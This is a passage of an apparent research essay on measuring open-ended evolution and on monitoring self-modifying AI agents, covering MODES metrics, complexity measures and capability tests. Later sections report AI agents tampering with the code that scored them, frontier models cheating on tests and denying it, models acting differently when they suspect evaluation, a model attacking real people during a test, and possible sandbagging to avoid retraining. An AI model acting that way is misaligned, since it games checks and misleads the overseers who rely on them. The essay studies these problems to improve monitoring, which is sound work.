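The persistence filter is part of MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), a set of four measurements for evolving populations. Dolson and colleagues thought most attempts to classify systems as open-ended or not had been unproductive. They wanted numbers that researchers could compare between experiments, for example to find out how much more novelty a population produces when its mutation rate goes up.

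### The MODES toolbox

Every population keeps producing defective variants, so a raw count of new genomes mostly measures mutation. The persistence filter removes these variants by waiting for their lineages to die out. At generation A, the software gives every organism a label, which its offspring inherit. After t generations, it checks which labels are left. The organisms from generation A whose labels survived count as persistent, and the four measurements use only those organisms.

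The filter requires an organism's descendants to survive, but they don't have to resemble it. An organism with a harmful mutation can therefore pass if it has a successful descendant, as the organism just before EQU did.

The software then knocks out each site in a persistent genome, one at a time, and keeps only the sites whose loss lowers fitness. In Avida, it replaces the instruction with a blank instead of deleting it, because the distance between two instructions can affect what a program does. Two genomes that differ only in unused code then count as the same component.

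Let F be the set of components that pass the filter at the current checkpoint, F′ the set that passed at the previous one, and S an archive of all that had passed before now. The four metrics are:

change = number of components in F that are not in F′

novelty = number of components in F that are not in S

complexity = largest number of necessary sites in any component in F

ecology = −Σ P(c) × log₂ P(c), summed over the components c in F

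P(c) is component c's share of F. The ecology metric measures diversity and rises when there are more components or when their shares are more equal.

Suppose that p, q and r pass the filter now, that only p passed last time, and that the archive contains p and q. Change is 2, because q and r weren't in the previous set. Novelty is 1, because q had persisted at some earlier checkpoint and only r is new. If p has a share of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, diversity is

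1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits

If the three have 12, 15 and 9 necessary sites, complexity is 15. The software then adds r to the archive, so r can never count as novel again.

Comparing change with novelty shows whether a population is cycling through earlier states. When Dolson and colleagues penalized bit strings for resembling one another, change increased but novelty at the end of the run did not, presumably because the population kept returning to genomes it had already found. In Avida, the two measures followed almost the same curve, which implies little cycling.

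The archive can take up a lot of memory. Dolson and colleagues suggest storing it in a Bloom filter, a compact record that occasionally identifies a new component as one it already contains. They accept these errors because the effect is a more conservative novelty count. Someone worried about missing a new ability would want to keep such errors as rare as possible, which takes more memory.

### How long to wait

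Waiting a few generations removes most harmful mutants. Neutral ones take much longer to disappear, because a lineage can survive for a long time by luck. In a well-mixed asexual population of N organisms without selection, it typically takes 2N generations until all living organisms descend from one member of the original population, and can take far longer. Selection shortens this time considerably, so Dolson and colleagues usually set t equal to N.

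They tested filter lengths (t) of 500 to 2,000 generations on Avida populations of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 without tasks, and also tested 4,000 generations on the largest population. Since these organisms could succeed only by copying themselves faster, change should usually be 0 or 1 at each checkpoint, depending on whether a fitter genotype had taken over. Longer filters let fewer components through and so reduced change. With t equal to the population size, average change was statistically compatible with 1. Shorter filters gave much more variable results, and longer ones reduced the noise only a little further.

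A long filter delays results. The EQU experiments had populations of 3,600, so with t equal to the population size, a component would have counted only 3,600 generations after it appeared, more than a fifth of the run. A component whose descendants died out sooner would never have counted, whatever it could do. The filter is therefore better suited to reconstructing a population's history than to giving early warning. With AI agents, researchers would also have to decide what counts as a generation, since an agent may rewrite a file ten times in an hour and then leave it unchanged for weeks.

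### Is persistence enough?

Channon argues that the filter cannot replace a neutral shadow, because useless components can persist too. He had used a one-step version of the filter himself, but only alongside a shadow and only to remove isolated occurrences. He still considers the idea a promising step toward a filter that could exclude useless components that persist.

A rough calculation shows how many lineages can survive by luck alone. If there is no selection and t equals the population size, the standard formula from population genetics gives an average of about 2.4 members of a large starting population with living descendants. Doubling t only reduces this to about 1.4. A population that is only drifting could therefore show change at many checkpoints. Reducing genomes to their necessary sites helps, because differences in unused code no longer count, but some necessary sites can hold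 any of several instructions, so drift at those sites can still count as change.

The bit-string experiments also support Channon. Dolson and colleagues themselves attribute the lasting novelty at the doubled mutation rate to drift, which preserved new lineages for longer than t.

Dolson and colleagues accept this weakness partly because a shadow is hard to build. They also regard drift as an important part of evolution, so they see the weaker filtering mainly as an advantage. Ferguson and Ofria's replays partly support this view, since a method designed to remove neutral changes would tend to discard some of the steps that made learning likely. Dolson and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to use both methods in turn. The filter can show that a population has changed, but showing that a particular component is useful requires a shadow or a direct test.

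With either method, researchers must also decide whether a rising curve will eventually level off. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several mathematical models to the data and using the long-run limit of the best one, instead of judging by eye. Other researchers have used this approach to argue that fitness in Lenski's *E. coli* populations is growing without bound.

Dolson and colleagues applied all four MODES metrics to bit strings, and Soros adapted an earlier version to Chromaria. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* is therefore too harsh in criticizing MODES as limited to specific systems, with some metrics that make sense only in Avida. But the knockout step requires a genome with separate parts and some measure of fitness. An AI agent's notes may not divide neatly into parts, and an agent without an assigned task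 has no obvious measure of fitness.

### Other ways to measure complexity

Counting necessary sites gives the same weight to a site that must hold one particular instruction and a site where several would do. Physical complexity, a measure that Christoph Adami helped to develop, gives partial credit. Adami and C G (2021), in *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations*, start with a large set of sequences that all perform the same function. Each has L sites, and each site holds one of D symbols. If p is the share of sequences that have a given symbol at site i, the entropy of that site is

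H(i) = −Σ p × log p, summed over the D symbols, with logarithms to base D

When every sequence has the same symbol at a site, its entropy is 0. The function apparently requires that symbol, so the site contributes one full unit of information. When all symbols are equally common, the entropy is 1 and the site contributes nothing. Adding up the sites gives

physical complexity ≈ L − [H(1) + H(2) + … + H(L)]

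In Avida's 26-instruction language, a site where two instructions are equally common has an entropy of log₂₆ 2, or about 0.21. It therefore contributes 0.79 units, but would add a full point to a count of necessary sites.

This formula is approximate because it treats the sites as independent. Suppose a sequence has two binary sites and works only if it is 00 or 11. Each site is 0 half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit and the formula gives 0 bits of information. But knowing one site determines the other, so the true joint entropy is 1 bit and the information is also 1 bit. Adami and C G correct for this by subtracting the entropy that pairs of sites share, then correcting for groups of three or more.

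Functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak proposed, measures how rare an ability is:

functional information = −log (share of all possible sequences that perform the function at the required level)

The two measures agree if all N working sequences are equally likely. The entropy of the working set is then log N. Subtracting this from the maximum of L units gives the functional information, −log (N ÷ Dᴸ).

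An exhaustive search of Avida programs with nine instructions found that 36,171 of the 26⁹ possible programs (about 5.4 trillion) can copy themselves. Their functional information is 5.77 units, so about 64 percent of the sequence is information. The same calculation for the earlier searches gives 5.9 units for programs of eight instructions and 5.1 for programs of 15. A larger share of longer programs can copy themselves, probably because there are more ways to fit the necessary code into them. Functional information therefore has to be reported together with program length.

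A measurement of functional information also has to specify the environment. Adami and C G cite research on HIV protease, an enzyme the virus needs. The enzyme's functional information fell when patients received antiviral drugs, because the enzyme no longer worked as well, and rose again as the virus evolved resistance.

Both measures require many sequences and can't be applied to a single genome. Researchers know tens of thousands of variants of HIV protease, for example, but these aren't a random sample of all possible sequences, so they can't be used to estimate what share of those sequences would work. In an evolving population, most organisms soon after a takeover are near-identical copies of a recent ancestor, so even their unused sites have low entropy. Physical complexity could then jump without any new ability appearing.

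Adami and C G also developed scores that measure how closely the symbols in a sequence, and combinations of those symbols, match those of known replicators. When the scores included combinations of four sites, they separated replicators almost completely from broken programs one mutation away. Simpler scores worked well with as few as 36 known replicators. A score like this could help a monitor recognize a known ability without running the program, but only after someone has found examples of that ability.

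### What single knockouts miss

A knockout test that removes one part at a time misses necessary parts that have a backup. Suppose an AI agent has two files that both explain how to log in to a database. If a tester deletes either one, the agent can still log in, so neither file seems necessary, even though the agent can't log in without at least one of them. One of the EQU organisms had redundant code of this kind.

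As Dolson and colleagues warn, fragile genomes may therefore appear more complex than robust ones. The error can even reverse a trend. If organisms evolve a backup copy of a vital routine, fewer sites appear necessary, although the organisms have lost nothing and become more robust.

Knocking out pairs of sites would reveal simple backups. A genome of 60 instructions has 1,770 pairs, which is manageable, but it also has 34,220 groups of three, and testing every possible combination is infeasible. Even a perfect count would not measure how well a program performs. In the bit-string experiments, the metric couldn't distinguish a population that had found an excellent solution from one stuck on a mediocre one, because changing almost any bit made either solution worse.

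*TerraLingua* avoids knockouts by measuring the complexity of agents' texts directly. Its score combines how sophisticated the vocabulary is, how poorly the text compresses, how poorly a language model predicts it and how deeply its sentences are nested. Because the score doesn't measure what a text enables an agent to do, it may rate a long, elaborate but useless plan above a two-line script that gives an agent a new ability.

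### Novelty that changes the description

All of these measures depend on a prior decision about what to track. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, argue that novelty makes sense only relative to a model, a description of what a system contains and how its parts can vary. The model itself uses more general concepts, which they call the meta-model and compare to the key of a map. They distinguish three kinds of novelty:

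- Variation is novelty within the model. A finch's beak gets longer, or a gene changes to a different version.
- Innovation changes the model. A new species joins an ecosystem, or an organism duplicates a gene, so there is an additional thing that can vary.
- Emergence changes the meta-model, because the existing concepts are no longer enough. Single cells form a multicellular organism, for example, or people pool their resources and start a company.

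Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can keep producing innovation or emergence. Whether something counts as innovation or emergence depends on what researchers already know. The first multicellular organism counts as emergence, but the next new kind counts only as innovation, because the concept of a multicellular organism now exists. Emergence also doesn't imply progress, since bacteria that come to live inside other organisms can lose much of their own complexity.

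Suppose a monitor logs how often each AI agent uses each tool. If agents start using one tool more often, the log captures that variation. If an agent writes a new tool, the monitor can record that innovation as long as its software accepts new entries. But if several agents divide up a job in a way that lets them do something none of them could do alone, the log may look normal, because the new ability belongs to the group and the monitor only has entries for individual agents.

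Banzhaf and colleagues see their classification as a complement to activity statistics. Once researchers know which kind of novelty they are looking at, they can measure how much of it there is, but someone must first recognize each new kind.

Activity statistics can also miss an old component acquiring a new function. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* raises this objection, which applies to the novelty metric in MODES as well. The paper proposes a measure, Ω, that tracks the state of the whole system instead of its components. Ω is high when a system visits several repeating cycles and stays in each for a long time. It goes to zero when the system settles into a single cycle or produces noise that never repeats. But the researchers fixed the list of variables in advance and acknowledge that this version can't capture changes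 in which variables matter.

### Measures devised after the event

In Stringmol, the system in which replicators evolved defenses against parasites, researchers initially classified each program as a replicator, a parasite or something else. Stepney and Hickinbotham (2021) explain in *What is a Parasite?* that this classification became inadequate as the programs evolved. A program could be a parasite on one replicator but work as a replicator with another, and some forms of copying no longer involved just two programs. Stepney and Hickinbotham therefore classified reactions instead of programs, and later whole networks of reactions.

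The researchers even had to rename the partners in a reaction. In the original design, one partner ran its code and the other was copied, so they called them "active" and "passive". In later reactions, either partner's code could run, so they switched to "first" and "second".

To classify a reaction, they run it under ideal conditions, in which the two programs always bind if they can, copying is error-free and there is always room for the product. This shows what the pair can do, which may differ from what happened on the crowded grid. They also record reactions that change nothing, since these still take up the programs' time.

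One property observed in Stringmol was movement, although Stringmol has no instruction for it. Every program stays in its own cell, but a reaction can destroy a program and leave an identical copy in a neighboring cell, so in effect the program has moved. Hardly anyone would have planned to measure this before the experiment. Stepney and Hickinbotham write that researchers can often define such properties precisely only after seeing an example.

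Stepney and Hickinbotham later developed this into a general argument, based on eight long Stringmol runs. They began with general measures, mainly a statistic of non-neutral evolutionary activity, and then devised specific ones for the innovations they found in the contest with parasites. They argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behavior, and therefore outside every measure based on that model. They think trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, and that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms behind it. Channon and colleagues agree that both general and specific measures are needed.

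*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) explicitly disagrees with Stepney and Hickinbotham, holding that quantifying open-endedness is both possible and important. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Stepney and Hickinbotham recommend starting with general measures and did so themselves. They argue convincingly that no fixed set of measures could be complete. Their argument is weaker as a case against general measures, which can still show a change that someone should investigate.

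Channon, who relies heavily on general statistics, also advises researchers to look at what has evolved. Direct observation may confirm the statistics or expose a flaw in them. It is easier with AI agents than in Geb because the agents leave notes and messages that people can read. But a population may produce far too many to read, and a single TerraLingua run can generate thousands of artifacts.

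### Language models as judges of novelty

*TerraLingua* uses another language model, the "AI Anthropologist", to rate the novelty of each new artifact from 0 (redundant) to 5 (highly novel). The model receives all earlier artifacts with their scores. It rates each new artifact five times, and the researchers use the average.

Because the scores are relative to what came before, a note saying "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 at the start of a run. An "energy sharing hub" that supposedly transferred 10 units of energy when activated received a 4. But artifacts in TerraLingua are only text, and agents have no action for activating them. The judge was rating the novelty of the idea, and the hub gave agents no new ability to transfer energy.

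TerraLingua checked the AI Anthropologist's analyses against human assessments and kept it outside the simulated world so that agents couldn't see its scores and try to raise them. Averaging five ratings reduces random variation, but not a bias that all five share. Since random text can also be novel, the researchers also consider whether artifacts build on a long line of earlier ones and whether they become more complex. However, the AI Anthropologist labels the agents' behavior using a fixed list of categories that the researchers developed from early runs. Its written summaries might mention a new kind of behavior, but the counts would not include it.

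Language models can be poor judges of novelty on harder material. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested several on sorting research ideas into five categories, from not novel to highly novel. It scored each category with F1, which combines how often a model is right when it chooses the category with how many of the true cases it finds. The best model averaged 17.2 out of 100 across the categories. No model correctly identified any idea in the lowest category, and most answers fell in categories 3 and 4.

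The models were typically wrong by only about one category, but this is weak evidence of skill, because a judge that always chose the middle category could never be wrong by more than two. The AI Anthropologist doesn't seem to avoid low scores in the same way, since it gave most artifacts a 0. Its task is probably easier, because it compares short texts with a supplied list, whereas judging a research idea requires knowledge of a whole field.

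Novelty can also be calculated without having a model judge it. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures how far a text's meaning is from the texts a model was trained on. As a check, one person chose the more novel or creative answer in each of 149 pairs of answers from two models. The choices matched the calculated scores in 83 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had picked two models they expected to differ greatly in novelty. They also caution that human judgments and their scores might not agree for other models or subjects.

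A judge that works well on human writing may not work on the output of AI agents. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six language models as judges of research ideas written by people and by language models. Small changes to the prompt caused large swings in accuracy, especially for the generated ideas. In one comparison, one judge was steadier than the other on human ideas, but its accuracy collapsed on generated ones. The paper also criticizes developers for often validating such judges on small or outdated datasets, or only on papers written by people. Anyone using a language model to look for novelty in an agent population should therefore test it on artifacts from similar agents, including some known copies, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

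## When populations adapt to the tests themselves

TerraLingua hid scores from its agents, which makes it harder for them to raise their scores on purpose. But a population can also adapt to a test that none of its members know about. If test results affect which variants survive, and offspring inherit the differences that led to those results, variants that score well become more common, whether or not they have the property the testers care about.

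Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose programs evolved in unexpected ways. The organizers picked the best of 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence that such surprises happen, but not of how often. They think, however, that the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers selected for something other than what they intended.

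### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

One anecdote comes from Charles Ofria's work with Avida. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to separate the advantage of performing rewarded tasks from that of robustness to harmful mutations. To study robustness alone, he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Avida paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

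Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they appeared not to replicate at all. Selection is enough to explain this, because Avida removed any mutant that copied faster in the test environment, but mutants that copied faster only outside it survived and outcompeted their neighbors.

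Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, so a single test was weak evidence about its behavior. Its chance of passing ten independent tests would have been about one in a thousand.

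Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This probably worked because Ofria was now measuring the advantage itself, so an organism couldn't benefit from copying faster without raising its measured rate. Doing the same for AI agents would be harder, because tracking their ordinary work would not reveal abilities that the work rarely requires.

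Ofria noticed the problem because he also had the replication rates from the main population, which were not used at that stage to decide which mutants to remove. If he had looked only at the test results, he would have concluded that his method was working.

### Scores that rise without the ability

Ofria's test penalized improvement, so the population adapted, and the test came to understate what organisms could do. Most tests reward high scores, so adaptation tends to make them overstate ability.

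Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, for example, wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that each network would have to learn this during its own life. Some networks scored well despite having almost no connections and ignoring most of their sensor input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its response after each reward or punishment, whatever the object was. The researchers fixed the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

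Anyone looking only at the score would have had reason to think these networks had learned to tell food from poison. Their structure showed that they hadn't, because a network can't learn about an object it barely senses. Someone testing an AI agent could run a similar check by removing the information a task is supposed to require and seeing whether the agent still succeeds.

Correcting a measure doesn't always help. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well just by being tall. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now did almost ten times better, but when Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. They consisted of a heavy head on a long pole, and as they fell headfirst,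 the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

A monitor for unplanned capability growth should flag a tenfold gain, but in this case it would have been a false alarm. GenProg, a program-repair system, produced a similar false success when it was supposed to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Lehman and colleagues point out that people had written those tests with human programmers in mind.

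### When observation becomes selection

A population can't adapt to a test in this way if the result has no effect on which variants survive. If researchers only record the result, a variant that happens to pass has no advantage over one that fails. The counters behind evolutionary activity statistics, for example, don't affect which variants survive.

Testing becomes a form of selection once operators act on the results. Suppose 1,000 agents in a population of 10,000 have an unwanted ability, and a test detects it in 990 of them but misses it in ten because of a quirk in how those ten work. The test remains accurate if the operators only record the result, but if they delete the 990, the only agents left with the ability all have the quirk that causes the test to miss it.

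Now suppose the ability is useful, so agents with it spread twice as fast as the others. After seven rounds of copying, there are 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280 of them for every 9,000 agents without it. About 12 percent of the population now has the ability, up from 10 percent at the start, but the test no longer detects it in any of them.

Deleting the agents gained the operators only a delay of about seven rounds. Without the deletions, the ability would have reached about 93 percent of the population in that time. The operators also no longer have a working test. If the ten misses had been pure chance, the missed agents' descendants would be no harder to detect than their ancestors, and the test would catch 99 percent of them again.

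Operators can also create this kind of selection without deleting anything, for example by restoring an earlier version whenever a test flags a change, or by copying new agents only from those with a clean record. Retraining can have a similar effect on a single model, because it may change how the model behaves on the test without removing the ability. Operators can hardly avoid all of this, since monitoring is of little use if nobody acts on the results, but they can keep some tests out of these decisions and use them to check the others.

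### Gaming by agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed gaming in a system where AI agents modify their own code and higher-scoring agents are more likely to become parents of new versions. In a side experiment, they scored each agent out of 2 on how well it prevented the underlying language model from claiming to have used a software tool when it hadn't.

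During a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It did so by interfering with the measurement code, which it had been instructed to leave alone, rather than by solving the problem. Another agent reduced the fault somewhat without gaming the test but scored lower, at 1.67, so selecting the agent with the highest score would have picked the wrong one.

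Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and found that it happened more often when agents could see the code that checked for the fault. Hiding the code did not prevent it entirely, since the code was hidden in the run with the false perfect score. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often objective hacking occurred in either case, and each agent faced only three tasks, so it is unclear how much hiding the code helped.

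Avida's mutations are random, and only the removal rule linked them to the test. Here, an agent reads the logs of its own evaluations and proposes what to change next. Information about the test therefore affects which changes an agent makes as well as which agents reproduce, and an agent may need far fewer attempts to find a weakness in the test. Zhang and colleagues kept a record of every modification, so investigators can see how a suspicious score arose. For their main experiments, they also tested the best agents on tasks that had not been used to select them.

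A model can even game a test that nobody is using to choose between variants. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor it used to detect cheating may have missed some attempts. A model that cheats may seem to have a capability it lacks, so when a score rises, someone should check how the model achieved it.

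### Models that suspect they are being tested

In December 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release testing of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure.

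The figure measures how often the possibility of a test came up, not how often it changed what the model did. It also doesn't show how well the model can tell a test from real use. If a model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, its suspicions wouldn't help it tell the two apart.

Anthropic's own figure is closer to measuring an effect on behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

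*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two Anthropic models were given a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that told the models the task measured agents' behavior reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The difference between the two successive models is large, but peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task.

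A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. So its belief that the people were simulated may not fully explain the attacks.

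These cases have a different cause from the one in Avida. Ofria's organisms adapted over generations, as a test removed some of them and the survivors passed on their traits. A model can infer from its instructions or surroundings that it may be in a test and change its behavior the first time it encounters that test, so keeping the test out of selection doesn't prevent this problem. The direction of the error is also harder to predict. Avida's removal rule favored organisms that appeared to copy slowly, but a model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would.

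A model might also consider what will happen after the test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* suggests that a model might deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release, or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values. Avida's organisms couldn't anticipate anything, and Ofria's removal rule affected them only by determining which survived.

The two causes can be hard to separate, because training also favors some behaviors over others and may have produced a model's response to tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

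Testers can respond as Ofria first did, by making the test more like normal conditions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. That was in April, well before Mythos 5.2, so newer models might do better. Even a perfectly realistic test would be vulnerable to selection if developers retrained a model every time it failed, because they could end up with a model that passes the test and still has the problem.

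## Whether self-modifying AI agents gain real capabilities

Many agents now save notes, write tools or edit their own code as they work, which makes them harder to test because they change between tests. Developers usually cite rising scores as evidence that these changes have made the agents more capable. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked this for three well-known designs. Scores rose in all three, but two never gained a capability by the researchers' definition, and the third gained one and then began to lose it.

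### Inheritance, variation and selection

Most self-modifying agents run on a language model that doesn't change, so anything they learn has to be in their artifacts. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a change as self-evolution only if it persistently affects how the agent solves later tasks, so editing code to finish the current job doesn't qualify. Agents can inherit several kinds of material that do:

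| Inherited material | How it changes | What determines whether it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avida genome | Random copying errors | How fast the organism reproduces |
| Memories | The agent writes notes about past tasks | Limits on memory size |
| Skills | The agent writes or revises programs and procedures | Checks before saving |
| Code | The agent edits the program that runs it | Test scores |
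| Prompts and workflows | An agent or optimizer rewrites instructions or reorders steps | Test scores |

An Avida organism always runs its own genome, but an agent with hundreds of saved files may open only a few of them, so a file can last a long time without affecting anything. Avida also makes random edits, while a language model proposes sensible ones, which is why *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early program-writing method as using language models as "intelligent mutation operators".

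The best reason to compare self-modifying AI agents with digital organisms is that the methods for studying digital organisms work whether a change was deliberate or accidental. In both cases, researchers can remove a part, restart from a saved ancestor or compare two versions. The sources of error are also the same, since an artifact can persist without being useful and a score can rise without any new ability.

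But the results may not carry over even if the methods do. The EQU function was clearly new when it appeared in Avida, but a language model may already be able to write a chess engine, and saving the engine to a file may only spare the model the work of writing it again. Waiting times measured under random mutation are also a poor basis for forecasts about agents that edit deliberately.

Developers can also replace the underlying model overnight, which might matter more than anything the agents have accumulated. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) found in *Voyager* that their Minecraft-playing agent collected 5.7 times as many kinds of item when GPT-4 wrote its code as when GPT-3.5 did. Monitoring only the agent's artifacts would have given no warning of that change.

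### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave agents a memory of written lessons. The agent attempts a task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a language model writes a note about what went wrong. The agent reads the note before trying again. The memory usually held only one to three notes, because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text.

In text-based household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, agents with these notes completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials. Agents that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials. On factual questions, written reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than keeping a record of the last attempt did alone.

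These agents were retrying tasks they had just failed, so the results don't show that the notes help with new tasks. Ban and colleagues also cite an analysis of Reflexion's published logs from 16 household environments where the notes had become repetitive. None of the 121 notes named the correct object, so an agent's memory can grow without gaining useful information.

### Voyager

Voyager plays Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's situation, writes a program for it, and revises the program using error messages and feedback from the game. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager saves the program in a skill library to retrieve and build on later. If the program still fails after four rounds of revision, Voyager moves on to another task.

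To test the library, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library mainly made the agent faster. Making a diamond pickaxe, for example, took an average of 19 rounds with the library and 36 without.

Voyager's library made Voyager faster and let another agent, AutoGPT, do things it had previously failed to do, though not reliably. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with the library. Testing an artifact only with the agent that wrote it could therefore miss its effects on other agents.

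### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system chooses a parent agent, which picks an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins a permanent archive. The system favors parents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive could be chosen.

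The first agent solved 20 percent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent. Among other improvements, it edited files more precisely and made several attempts at a problem before choosing the best one.

In one control, the first agent made all the modifications, and gains soon tapered off. In another, the system kept only the latest working version, so one bad change made further progress harder. The best agent's lineage included two agents that scored lower than their parents, much as the lineage that led to EQU had lost fitness along the way.

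*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its descendants' performance. Ban and colleagues report that on 60 software tasks, its ratings had a correlation of 0.778 with how productive an agent's descendants were, compared with 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent's own score seems to be a poor guide to its potential, as with Ferguson's digital organisms.

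Zhang and colleagues also ran the original and evolved code with different models, which helps show whether the model matters more than what agents accumulate. These are the percentages of SWE-bench tasks solved:

| Underlying model | Original code | Evolved code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during evolution | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

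Switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the score with the original code but raised it by nearly ten points with the evolved code. The model was decisive in Minecraft, but here the accumulated code mattered more, and the new model and evolved code worked best together. A new model may therefore gain abilities from old artifacts in combinations that neither its developer nor the agents' operators have tested.

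### Five properties of a capability

Ban and colleagues write that developers usually rely on three signs of success: artifacts accumulate, behavior changes when the agent loads them, and scores rise. They propose five properties to test instead:

1. Artifact formation: the agent has saved something lasting that later decisions draw on.
2. Behavioral activation: in the same situation, the agent acts differently with the artifact than without it, by more than random variation.
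3. Task-relation realization: the changed actions serve the task better overall.
4. Boundary-safe reuse: in actual use, no other part of the system cancels an established benefit.
5. Capability extension: a later version adds benefits while keeping the old ones.

The researchers test the properties in order and stop at the first failure. A capability has formed once the third and fourth properties both hold, a point they call the checkpoint.

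The researchers chose freestyle Gomoku, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 15 by 15 board and the first to get five in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the model receives the board as a list of coordinates and has to work out the lines. Researchers can restore any position exactly, and a program can list the good moves.

Versions of all three designs evolved with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against the same three programmed opponents. Ban and colleagues then froze each system with all its artifacts and tested it in three ways:

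- They presented 1,876 fixed positions with and without the evolved artifacts. For Reflexion, the comparison was an empty memory. For Voyager it was the first round of skills, and for the Darwin Gödel Machine the initial strategy.
- They played 20 full games against the strongest opponent and checked whether the system won whenever it could do so in one move.
- They compared successive versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine position by position.

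A language model can choose different moves in the same position even when the system hasn't changed. To measure this noise, the researchers ran the model twice with an empty memory on 1,756 of the positions, and 46.7 percent of its moves differed between the runs. With memories loaded, 59.8 to 78.2 percent of moves differed from the first empty-memory run. The memories had an effect, but someone without this noise baseline would have greatly overestimated it. Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine didn't need a noise baseline because their evolved code chose the moves and always chose the same move in the same position.

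### Fewer illegal moves

Reflexion's memories appeared to improve its play. On the 1,756 positions, the share of good moves rose from 8.0 percent to between 9.2 and 10.3 percent. That share is a product of two others:

share of good moves = share of legal moves × share of legal moves that are good

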